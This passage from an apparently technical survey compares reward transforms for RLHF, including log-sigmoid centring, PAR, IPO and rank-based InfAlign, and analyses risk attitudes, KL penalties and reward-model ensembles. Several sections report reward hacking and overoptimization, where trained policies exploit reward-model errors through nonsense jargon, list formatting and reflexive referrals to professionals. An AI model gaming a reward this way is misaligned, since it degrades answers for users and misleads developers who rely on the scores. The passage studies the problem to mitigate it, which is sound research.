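The quick rise refers to the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the model that supplied the references. Typical responses then have centred scores around zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, but bad responses score much lower, where it is nearly flat. Raising a response from six points below the reference to four points below adds 1.98 to the LSC reward and only 0.016 to the PAR reward. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 8% of the base model's responses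 start more than four points below a randomly drawn reference. PAR still favours improving these responses, because Fu and colleagues used a λ of only 0.005, at which even a gain of 0.016 multiplies the odds of the better response by 22. But the incentive is weaker than for average responses, and a developer mainly worried about occasional terrible answers would probably want a different curve.

In the three-response prompt with B as the reference, PAR's convex part offsets its concave part, so the winning probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% are evenly spaced, as the raw scores are. Training on PAR at λ = 0.18 therefore gives the same policy as training on the raw score at λ = 1. At λ = 1, LSC multiplies the odds of B against A by 5 and of C against B by 1.8, and no λ on the raw score can produce these unequal factors. PAR discourages the pursuit of high scores only once most responses score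 above the reference.

Fu and colleagues also tried steeper curves, such as σ(2z) and σ(3z), and the hyperbolic tangent, which is σ(2z) stretched to run from −1 to 1. Only σ(z) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response would be preferred to the reference. Using σ(3z) assumes that raters are three times as consistent, in log-odds, as their comparisons showed. They also tested σ(3(z − 3)), which is almost flat at the reference and reaches 0.5 only for responses that would beat the reference 95% of the time. They leave open how quickly the reward should rise and saturate.

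### Three rewards from one probability

Let p = σ(z) be the probability that a response beats the reference. The centred raw score is the logit of p, log(p/(1 − p)). LSC is log p, and PAR with one reference is p. The three differ in how much the reward rises as p increases, and the table shows the gain from one more percentage point.

| Improvement in p | Raw score: logit p | LSC: log p | PAR: p |
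|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The raw score rises almost 18 times as much for a percentage point of win probability near certainty as for one in the middle of the range. LSC behaves like the raw score for very poor responses and like PAR for excellent ones. At λ = 0.05, PAR and LSC both favour the 0.999 response over the 0.99 response by a factor of 1.20, so the choice between them depends on how to treat poor responses.

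PAR's curve is also S-shaped only when plotted against the score. It is a straight line when plotted against p, and the average PAR reward is the policy's estimated win rate against the reference. Whether a transform is concave therefore depends on which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, treat this choice as the central one in preference learning. They write the training objective as

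E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − λ · KL(π‖π0)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed policy that supplies responses for comparison, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Setting Ψ to the logit recovers ordinary RLHF if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The logit of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) is r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ only subtracts a constant. Under the same condition, DPO has the same optimal policy.

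They argue for a bounded Ψ because an unbounded one can stop the KL penalty from keeping the policy near its starting point. Suppose raters always prefer y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite gap between the scores, and the optimal policy then never produces y′, however large λ is. Unanimity in the data also needn't reflect a real consensus. If raters actually prefer y 80% of the time and the data contain three comparisons of the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y.

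They propose setting Ψ to the identity, so that the reward is p averaged over the comparison responses, and call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). Suppose y always beats y′, each response ties with itself, and the comparison responses are half y and half y′. The average winning probabilities of y and y′ are then 75% and 25%. The policy multiplies the odds of y against y′ by exp(0.5/λ), which is finite for any positive λ and equals 1.65 at λ = 1 and 148 at λ = 0.1.

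LSC meets only half of this standard. Its upper bound limits how far the policy shifts toward a response that is certain to win, but a response that is certain to lose gets a reward of log 0, or minus infinity, so the policy gives it zero probability at any λ. PAR meets both halves, and with many references it estimates the same reward as IPO. In practice, IPO learns directly from the comparisons and doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, whereas PAR computes its probabilities from the reward model's scores.

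The objection applies less strongly to RLHF than to DPO, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model never outputs infinite scores, and its imperfect fit to unanimous preferences acts as a restraint that DPO lacks. The objection is therefore about overfitting to a small number of comparisons. It doesn't settle whether a bounded reward also protects against a reward model that is wrong about unfamiliar responses.

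### Ranks in place of scores

LSC and PAR both treat the size of a score gap as meaningful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that it means much. They argue that if developers only observe comparisons, it isn't clear that a true numerical quality exists beyond the ordering. They also note that the number of comparisons needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model grows exponentially with the largest score. A gap of 7 points, for example, implies one loss in about 1,100 comparisons, so a few thousand labels give almost no information about whether the gap is 7 or 9.

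They therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner between two typical responses, which no strictly increasing transform can change. With this measure, they prove that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is statistically optimal for the win rate, although it can still exploit the reward model's flaws if N is too large. They also prove that a model that rarely picks the wrong winner can still lead to a low average true reward, because order alone doesn't show how much true reward each mistake loses.

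InfAlign (Balashankar et al.) applies a function Φ to a response's rank Q, the probability that it outscores a fresh sample from the base model, and trains on Φ(Q) with ordinary PPO. Because Q depends only on the order of the scores, the reward model's arbitrary zero point and units don't affect it. For any prompt, Q is also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the base model's own responses, provided no two have the same score, so a Φ chosen for one reward model will suit another.

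Q is closely related to PAR. With many references, PAR averages the probability of winning each comparison, while Q averages a 1 or 0 for each, as if raters always preferred the higher-scoring response. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred would make PAR nearly equal to Q.

Ranking answers within each prompt discards the size of the score differences. If the base model's answers score between 3.00 and 3.02 on one prompt and between −4 and 4 on another, the ranks still run from 0 to 1 on both. Training therefore pushes just as hard towards the best answer where the differences are trivial as where they are large.

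In practice, Balashankar and colleagues estimate the rank by sampling 100 base responses for each prompt and counting how many the new response beats. Their error bound gives a 95% chance that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true rank. The estimate also acts as a hard cap, because any response that outscores all 100 samples gets a rank of exactly 1, whether it is the best in two hundred or the best in a million.

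### Which function of the rank is best

The best Φ depends on how the developer will use the trained model. If users see a single response, the natural target is the plain win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained policy beats the base model. This equals the average of Q over the policy's responses, so the best Φ is the identity. Balashankar and colleagues report that the logarithm, which corresponds to imitating best-of-N sampling, is almost as good.

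Often, though, the developer applies best-of-N sampling to the trained model. Comparing the result with best-of-N sampling from the base model changes the optimal function. Its slope at rank u is

Φ′(u) = N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1)

where F(u) is the share of the trained policy's responses that rank below u. An improvement at rank u matters only if the response is the best of its group, which requires the other N − 1 to rank below it. It also has to overtake the base model's best response, which is most likely to lie near the top. Both conditions favour high ranks. With N = 1, the slope is 1 everywhere and the function is the identity again.

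The slope depends on the trained policy, which depends on Φ, so Balashankar and colleagues solve for the policy and Φ together by repeated substitution. For best-of-4, the resulting Φ gives the highest win rate at each KL divergence in their calculations, above both the identity and the logarithm. The simpler function e^(10u) does nearly as well, but for best-of-2 they found that e^(5u) works better than e^(10u).

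These functions are convex. With e^(10u), moving a response from rank 0.9 to the top is worth about 55 times as much as moving one from 0.5 to 0.6. A policy that gets several attempts can tolerate some bad ones, so aiming for excellent responses helps even if it lowers the average. When an attacker instead samples N responses to a harmful request and uses the worst, the best function is concave, and −e^(−10u) is nearly optimal for N = 4. The logarithm is not ideal in that case, but it does better than the identity.

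Training results broadly matched the calculations. Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2 policies and compared them with ordinary PPO, IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-N sampling. The identity transform gave a better trade-off between plain win rate and KL divergence than these methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarisation. The transform e^(10u) gave best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher than the best alternative for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarisation. For harmlessness, the negative exponential raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%.

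The optimality results assume that the reward model used for training also determines which response wins, so they can't show which function is safest when the reward model is wrong. The experiments used a separate, larger reward model as the judge, but it was trained on the same preference datasets and could share some of the training reward model's mistakes. Such mistakes matter most for the convex functions, because these reward the policy mainly for producing responses that the reward model ranks near the top.

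## What attitude to risk a curved reward implies

Balashankar and colleagues chose convex functions for best-of-N sampling. Economists would call these risk-seeking and the log-sigmoid risk-averse. Both terms describe choices between lotteries, but a reward model gives each response one fixed score, so it isn't obvious what the lottery is. The same transform can be risk-averse about one source of variation and risk-seeking about another.

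### Measuring risk aversion

Suppose a coin flip decides whether a response has a centred score of −2 or 2. The average score is 0. The average LSC reward is −1.13, which is lower than the −0.69 for a certain score of 0, so the spread has a cost. By Jensen's inequality, no concave curve can favour the spread:

E[u(z)] ≤ u(E[z])

For a convex curve the inequality points the other way, and for a straight line the two sides are equal.

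The cost is easier to grasp in points of score. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the certain score that earns the same reward as the lottery does on average. For this coin flip under LSC it is −0.74, so the spread costs 0.74 points. There is a general formula for small spreads. If a lottery has variance v around z, its average reward is about u(z) + ½v·u″(z), while giving up c points for certain changes the reward to about u(z) − c·u′(z). Setting these equal gives c = ½v·A(z), where

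A(z) = −u″(z)/u′(z)

Economists compare the risk attitudes of utility functions using the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. It is positive for a risk-averse curve and negative for a risk-seeking one, and multiplying the transformed reward by a positive constant doesn't change it. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the measure has a simple form for each transform.

| Transform | Slope u′ | Second derivative u″ | Absolute risk aversion |
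|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LSC | 1 − σ(z) | −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | σ(z) |
| PAR | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)) | 2σ(z) − 1 |
| IRT above τ | (1 + r − τ)^(−ρ) | −ρ(1 + r − τ)^(−ρ−1) | ρ/(1 + r − τ) |
| IRT below τ | b | 0 | 0 |

LSC's risk aversion equals the probability that the response beats the reference, so it rises from near zero for terrible responses to near one for excellent ones. Economists usually assume the opposite for money, that a rich person accepts a gamble of a given size more readily than a poor one. IRT follows that pattern above its threshold. PAR's risk aversion is the probability of beating the reference minus the probability of losing to it, so it is risk-seeking below the reference.

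The formula does not account for the kink in IRT at τ, where the slope drops from b to 1. A coin flip between ε points below τ and ε points above it is equivalent to a certain score about ε(b − 1)/(2b) points below τ. This gap is a quarter of ε at b = 2, the value Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose. It shrinks in proportion to the spread, whereas the gap from a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the spread. For small spreads the kink therefore matters far more than the curvature.

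The next table gives the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between scores two points below and two points above a centre. IRT uses b = 2 and ρ = 1, with τ at the reference.

| Centre of the coin flip | Raw score | LSC | PAR | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −4.05 | −2.74 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.74 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.71 | 2.74 | 3.58 |

LSC and PAR treat good responses almost identically. For bad ones, PAR gives an even gamble between scores of −6 and −2 the same average reward as a certain score of −2.74. The gamble's average score is only −4, so a policy trained with PAR earns more reward by gambling than by reliably scoring −4. These figures depend on the assumption that a one-point difference in score means the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale, which comparisons alone don't establish.

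### Which lottery?

With one prompt and no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. A strictly increasing transform doesn't change which response scores highest, so its curvature has no effect. Curvature matters only when something stops the policy from putting all its probability on that response.

One such obstacle is randomness that the policy can't control. A language model often can't tell in advance whether a detailed answer will be right. Suppose a short answer always scores 2, a detailed answer scores 0 or 4.4 with equal probability, and the reference scores 2.2. The detailed answer has the higher average raw score (2.2 against 2) and the higher average reward under PAR (0.50 against 0.45). The short answer has the higher average reward under LSC (−0.80 against −1.21) and also under IRT. If the model could learn to produce the 4.4 answer reliably, that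 answer would have the higher reward under all four.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this kind of risk directly by training on the conditional value at risk, which is the average return in the worst cases. It takes the scores of an existing reward model as given.

Scores also vary between prompts. All prompts share one network, so an update that helps with one can hurt with another. Under LSC, raising a response from −4 to −3 adds 0.97 to the reward, while lowering one from 4 to 3 subtracts only 0.03, so one such gain offsets about 32 such losses. Under the raw score, it offsets one. The same is true under PAR, because its curve is equally flat at both ends. An economist would describe LSC here as averse to inequality between prompts rather than to risk, since no prompt's score need be uncertain.

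When a reward sums several attributes, curvature also changes the trade-offs between them. The remaining case is the KL penalty, which applies in almost every run and has the largest effect on the implied attitude to risk.

### How the KL penalty favours spread

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective peaks when the policy equals π*. Its value there is λ log Z(x), and since Z(x) is the average of exp(u/λ) over the base policy's responses, this can be written as

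V(x) = λ log E_π0[exp(u/λ)]

With u = r, V is the certainty equivalent of the base policy's scores for someone with utility function exp(r/λ). That function is convex, with constant absolute risk aversion −1/λ. If the base scores are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, then V = m + v/(2λ), so a wider spread raises the value of a prompt. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the base policy's average score is 1.10 and V is 2.44.

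"Risk-seeking" is a slightly misleading label for this. Training shifts probability towards the base policy's good responses, so a wider spread offers more to choose from, but the trained policy faces no net risk. Korbak and colleagues show that the KL penalty can be folded into the reward, which becomes u + λ(log π0 − log π) for each response. At the optimum this sum equals V for every response. In the example, A, B and C all come to 2.44, because the penalty on C exactly offsets its higher score.

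The preference for spread still affects what the policy writes. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are short and all score 2, while the other half are detailed and score 0 or 4 equally often. This time the policy can learn which detailed answers score 4. Training scales the probability of each style in proportion to its average of exp(r/λ), which at λ = 1 is 7.4 for short answers and 27.8 for detailed ones. The trained policy therefore gives detailed answers 3.8 times as often as short ones, although both styles had an average score of 2 before training.

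With a transform, the curve that matters is exp(u/λ) rather than u. Differentiating it twice gives its absolute risk aversion:

A_eff = A − u′/λ

The first term is the transform's own risk aversion, and the second is the push towards spread that comes from the KL penalty. Under LSC the effective curve is σ(z)^(1/λ), and

A_eff = σ(z) − (1 − σ(z))/λ

This is positive only when σ(z)/(1 − σ(z)), which equals e^z, exceeds 1/λ. The effective curve is therefore concave only above z = ln(1/λ). Below that point the optimum favours a wider spread of scores, even though LSC is concave everywhere. A weaker KL penalty raises this threshold.

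The last column of the table below gives the share of base responses above the boundary, assuming that a prompt's base scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and that the reference is at their 85th percentile, where Wang and colleagues set it for helpfulness.

| λ | Effective curve is concave above | Chance of beating the reference there | Share of base responses above |
|---|---|---|---|
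| 1 | z = 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 0.14 | z = 2.0 | 88% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | z = 3.0 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | z = 3.9 | 98% | 0.1% |

The lower three rows span the range of λ that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness, so if training came close to the optimum, it was risk-seeking over nearly everything the base policy writes. LSC makes it much less risk-seeking than the raw score does. At the reference score with λ = 0.05, A_eff is −9.5 with LSC and −20 with the raw score. With the reference at 2, LSC gives the two styles of answer equal weight at λ = 1. At λ = 0.05 it multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by about 41,000, compared with about 10¹⁷ for the raw score.

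The other transforms are no more risk-averse. With ρ = 1, IRT's effective curve above the threshold is (1 + r − τ)^(1/λ). At the λ of 0.2 that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, this is a fifth power, which is convex, so only the kink at τ makes the result risk-averse. At the λ of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, PAR's effective curve is concave only above z = 5.3, where a response beats the reference 99.5% of the time.

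Real training stops short of π*, so these exponents overstate how far a policy moves. But they show that a transform's name doesn't reliably indicate the whole procedure's attitude to risk. If a developer adds a concave curve and then lowers λ to recover the lost KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues had to, the lower λ undoes part of the risk aversion.

### Spread in scores and errors in scores

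None of this involves doubt about whether the scores are right. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, separate aversion to spread in outcomes from aversion to not knowing how the world works. Let μ stand for one possible model of the world, R for the return, and U for a concave utility function. The two objectives are then

- average over μ of E_μ[U(R)], for spread in outcomes
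- average over μ of U(E_μ[R]), for uncertainty about the model

They argue that the second matters more in problems such as autonomous driving, where the system behaves almost deterministically and most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Reward-model scores are similar, because the score of a given response is fixed but nobody knows how well it matches people's judgment.

A transform of one reward model's score can't account for doubt about whether that score is right, because the score doesn't measure that doubt. To estimate it, developers often train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training samples, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose four reward models score two responses. All four give the first a centred score of 2. Three give the second a 4 and one gives it −4, so its mean is also 2, but the models disagree about it.

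| Rule for combining the four scores | Agreed response (2, 2, 2, 2) | Disputed response (4, 4, 4, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid of the mean | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Mean of the log-sigmoids | −0.13 | −1.02 |
| Mean of the sigmoids | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Lowest score | 2 | −4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | −6 |

The two responses get the same reward if the curve is applied to the mean score. They can get different rewards if it is applied to each member's score before averaging, but this penalises disagreement only where the curve is concave. If every score were four points lower, the average sigmoid would be 0.12 for the agreed response and 0.38 for the disputed one, so PAR would reward disagreement. The average log-sigmoid would still favour the agreed response (−2.13 against −2.52), though by less than before.

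Each member also needs its own reference, because separately trained members can have different arbitrary constants for the same prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that these constants can inflate the standard deviation across members without any real disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured the effect with ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. On a benchmark's reasoning prompts, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the better response's score but only 0.09 for the gap between the better and worse responses. On chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. If the members' errors on the two responses were independent and of similar size, the variance of the gap would be about double that of a single score. Arbitrary offsets therefore accounted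 for much of the apparent disagreement, including almost all of it on the reasoning prompts.

A concave transform can still protect indirectly against reward-model errors. If the highest scores are the least reliable, as Gao and colleagues' account of overoptimization suggests, flattening the top of the scale reduces the incentive to exploit those errors. It also reduces the incentive to reach high scores that are correct, and it doesn't help when the reward model rates a terrible response as average.

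### Pessimism about the reward model

Averaging over uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a planner cautious. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which studies robots that treat a designer's reward function as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants, notes that maximising expected reward over the possible reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. To be cautious, a planner has to explicitly penalise variance or consider the worst case.

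For language models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined the scores of several reward models in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The paper doesn't count the mean as conservative, since one model that badly overrates a response can pull it up. The lowest score avoids this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. None of the three rules helps if all the models share the same mistake.

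Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the distribution p of possible scores for a response with a worse one, Q, and pays κ times the KL divergence between them. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

min over Q of E_Q[r] + κ·KL(Q‖p) = −κ log E_p[exp(−r/κ)]

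The adversary shifts probability towards low scores by reweighting p in proportion to exp(−r/κ). When κ is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps it close to p, and the result is close to the mean. As κ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest possible score. If p is normal with mean m and variance v, the result is exactly m − v/(2κ), which is the variance rule with coefficient 1/(2κ).

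For the disputed response at κ = 1, the exact formula gives −2.61. The normal approximation gives −6, which is lower than the score from any of the four members. Hahami and colleagues warn about this failure but still recommend the approximation as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five members. They also suggest setting κ equal to the KL coefficient, which they present as a simplification. At λ = 0.05, this subtracts 10 points for a standard deviation of one point, so the estimated disagreement would have to match the true uncertainty closely. Their argument is theoretical, and they tested no policies.

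They derive a second formula with the opposite sign. In the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training that Korbak and colleagues proposed, exp(r/λ) acts as a likelihood. Averaging it over the possible scores gives an effective reward of λ log E_p[exp(r/λ)], which is above the mean score whenever the score is uncertain. This formula is the same as V(x), except that it averages over possible scores instead of the base policy's responses.

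LSC has the same problem. At λ = 0.05, its target corresponds to conditioning on 20 raters all preferring a response to the reference. If the raters judge by the same true score, and each of the four reward models is equally likely to give that score, the chance that all 20 prefer the response is 8% for the agreed response and 52% for the disputed one. Strict conditioning would therefore favour the disputed response by 6.6 to 1, whereas averaging the log-sigmoids at the same λ favours the agreed response by about 55 million to 1. The two calculations use the same curve and differ only in the order of averaging and exponentiating. A developer who wants caution about the reward model therefore has to build it in separately, and can't claim that it follows from conditioning on good responses.

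Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance that training leaves the policy worse than it started, judged by the true reward. In 1,000 runs of a simulation with three options, they added random noise to the true rewards and optimised a policy on the result. The policy ended up worse in 39% of runs when the optimisation ignored the size of the noise, and in 0.15% when it took the size into account. They also prove that, for small updates and normally distributed errors, penalising changes to the policy according to the covariance of the errors minimises this risk. The proof assumes that the errors average zero. A reward model that systematically favours long answers violates that assumption, and the members of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons are likely to share this bias.

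Experiments in 2026 gave mixed results, and the evidence is strongest for methods that measure how unusual a response is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The prediction error is large for unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of it from the reward model's score before choosing the best of N responses. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512, while with the penalty it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512.

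On a set of harder reasoning problems, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalised score, and 22.1% when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the most typical response. Much of the benefit there came from not using a bad reward model. Yu and colleagues only selected among finished responses, whereas a policy trained against the penalised score could learn to exploit the prediction error too.

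*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to testing a concave curve applied to each ensemble member. Its reward was the average of four evaluators' log-probabilities of answering "Yes" when assessing a solution. A log-probability is concave in the probability, so one evaluator's low probability pulls the average down sharply. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit. Still, a concave average penalises only disagreement, so it offers no protection once the policy finds wrong answers that every evaluator scores highly.

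Pessimism can also work without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on parts of the comparison data and derives an implied reward from each. It subtracts an average to remove arbitrary offsets, then takes the lowest reward across the ensemble.

Pessimism about scores is different from keeping the policy close to its starting point, which one paper suggests can backfire. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three policies with DPO at increasing penalties for departing from the base policy, then trained each further against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the penalty, from 31 to 43 to 146. This evidence is weak because three runs would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six,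 and because the proof sketch for the proposed mechanism implies the reverse of the proposition it is meant to support.

### Training that seeks risk on purpose

Other researchers want more risk-seeking in training because it helps a policy find solutions that it rarely tries. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for a prompt with

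(1/s) · log E_π[exp(s·r)]

where a positive s sets the strength of the risk-seeking. As s approaches zero this becomes the average reward, and as s grows it approaches the highest reward. The expectation is over the responses of the policy in training, whereas V(x) averages over those of the base policy.

They illustrate the benefit with a choice between 100 options, where the policy starts out concentrated on an option worth 0.6 and the best option is worth 1.0. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with s of 4 or more reached 1.0. They then used a version of GRPO to train five language models on maths problems with checkable answers. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose by about 4 percentage points on average, and accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved. Increasing s too far slows learning, and they recommend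 s = 2.

Here the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Any increasing transform only shifts and rescales it, so a curve like LSC would have no effect beyond changing λ. The risk-seeking objective, however, has an effect because it applies a curve after averaging over responses. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the objective is (1/s) · log(1 + p(e^s − 1)), which is concave in p. Seeking risk among the responses to one prompt therefore makes the objective risk-averse across prompts. At s = 2, the same small gain in p counts 7.4 times as much on a prompt the policy almost never solves as on one it almost always solves.

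*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several training methods in these terms. Each method maximises the average of some function g(p) over prompts, so its weight on a prompt is the slope g′(p). The table adds Jiang and colleagues' objective to that list.

| Method | g(p) | Weight at p = 10% | Weight at p = 50% | Weight at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
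| Risk-seeking objective, s = 2 | (1/s) · log(1 + p(e^s − 1)) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MaxRL, which maximises the log of p | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 · arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so it gives the most weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. In Arrow–Pratt terms, this makes GRPO risk-averse across prompts below a 50% success rate and risk-seeking above it, which is a side effect of the normalization. As s grows, the relative weights of the risk-seeking objective approach those of MaxRL. Sun and colleagues argue that MaxRL's logarithm lacks its usual statistical justification, because maximum likelihood's guarantees assume fixed data and a policy generates its own. They instead weight each prompt by the rank and density of its success rate among all prompts, and report better results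 than GRPO on several reasoning benchmarks.

Risk-seeking is easier to defend in these experiments than with a learned reward model, whose rare high scores may be errors. A checker that confirms the final answer is less likely to give a high reward by mistake, so a rare high reward is usually worth pursuing.

Seeking out uncertainty about the reward can help if new preferences will resolve it. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) trains a drone controller with an ensemble of reward models and adds a bonus where they disagree, the reverse of the pessimistic rules above. The bonus steers the controller into situations that the ensemble can't yet score reliably, and training then updates the reward models on new preferences. If a language-model policy trains against frozen reward models, their errors are never corrected, so a bonus for disagreement would only steer the policy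 towards those errors.

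## Does saturation reduce overoptimization?

If reward models are least reliable at very high scores, a transform that flattens at those scores should delay the point at which raising the score stops improving the answers. Two groups tested this with one reward model at a time and got conflicting results for LSC. Wang and colleagues found that LSC beat the raw score at every KL divergence they measured. Fu and colleagues found that LSC barely changed the policy's quality, while PAR, their own sigmoid transform, improved it substantially.

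### LSC at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's human comparisons, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on half of each set and used the other half to train the policy. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model they had first fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the helpfulness data. They trained it with PPO on the raw score and on LSC, using eight KL coefficients with each reward for helpfulness and six for harmlessness.

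The sweep over coefficients is the most useful part of the design. Quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point, so a comparison at a single coefficient can measure one method before its peak and the other after it. Wang and colleagues plotted win rates against each policy's KL divergence, which shows whether one reward gives better answers than another at the same divergence.

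They used two judges. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model that they trained on the same comparisons. An answer won if its T5-XXL score was above the 85th percentile of the base policy's answers for helpfulness, or above the 95th for harmlessness. The second was PaLM 2 Medium, a general language model that chose between an answer from the trained policy and one from the base policy. They sampled eight choices for each order of the two answers and took the majority. Under both judges, LSC had the higher win rate at every KL divergence, for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

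The T5-XXL result for helpfulness favours LSC partly by construction. An answer wins by scoring above the 85th percentile, which is also the reference that LSC uses. Scoring far above it earns no extra credit, although raw-score training rewards doing so. Wang and colleagues report that other percentiles gave consistent results. LSC also did better when PaLM 2 compared the answers with ordinary base answers, so the choice of percentile can't explain all of its advantage.

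They then compared the scores of answers from pairs of policies with about the same KL divergence, one trained on each reward. The LSC policies' answers had fewer very high and very low scores. When T5-XXL rescored the same answers, the reduction in overoptimization was clearest among those that the training reward model had scored highest.

Training on raw scores also produced two shortcuts. In the helpfulness runs, the policy wrote more and more of its answers as lists, and in the harmlessness runs, it repeatedly told users to consult a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer. LSC greatly reduced both. Wang and colleagues found the second shortcut by sorting a raw-trained policy's answers into topics and counting those that contained words such as "therapist" or "police". Because this search was based on the raw-trained policy's answers, it would miss any new shortcuts that LSC might have encouraged,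 so the shortcut counts are weaker evidence than the judges' verdicts.

### PAR at a single coefficient

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, Google's open 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. The reward model agreed with the held-out ratings about 70% of the time. They trained every policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts, with λ fixed at 0.005, and then ran two benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers the policy's answer to the starting model's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the advantage long answers tend to have. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

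| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardising | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the policy. When asked for presentation slides about microchips in aerospace, one policy produced a string of impressive technical words that made no sense. Another, trained on a different dataset, was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas and described Caribbean beaches at length.

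LSC prevented almost all of this damage, and its result is less bad than it looks from the 47.6% win rate. It beat the starting model on MT-Bench, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 53.8% before the length correction, which lowered the rate because LSC's answers were 73% longer than the starting model's. But min-max and PAR did far better on AlpacaEval, and it is still unclear why LSC clearly beat its baseline in one study and trailed its rivals in the other.

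### Why LSC's results differ

The KL coefficient, λ, probably matters most. Fu and colleagues used 0.005 throughout, whereas the smallest values Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness were about 0.02 with LSC and 0.09 with the raw score. Bradley–Terry scores share a unit, log-odds, so these values are roughly comparable, which makes Fu and colleagues' penalty at least 4 times weaker with LSC and 18 times weaker with the raw score. A weak penalty also moves LSC's bend up by ln(1/λ), which is 5.3 points at λ = 0.005. Few answers score that far above the reference, so LSC acted much like the raw score in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

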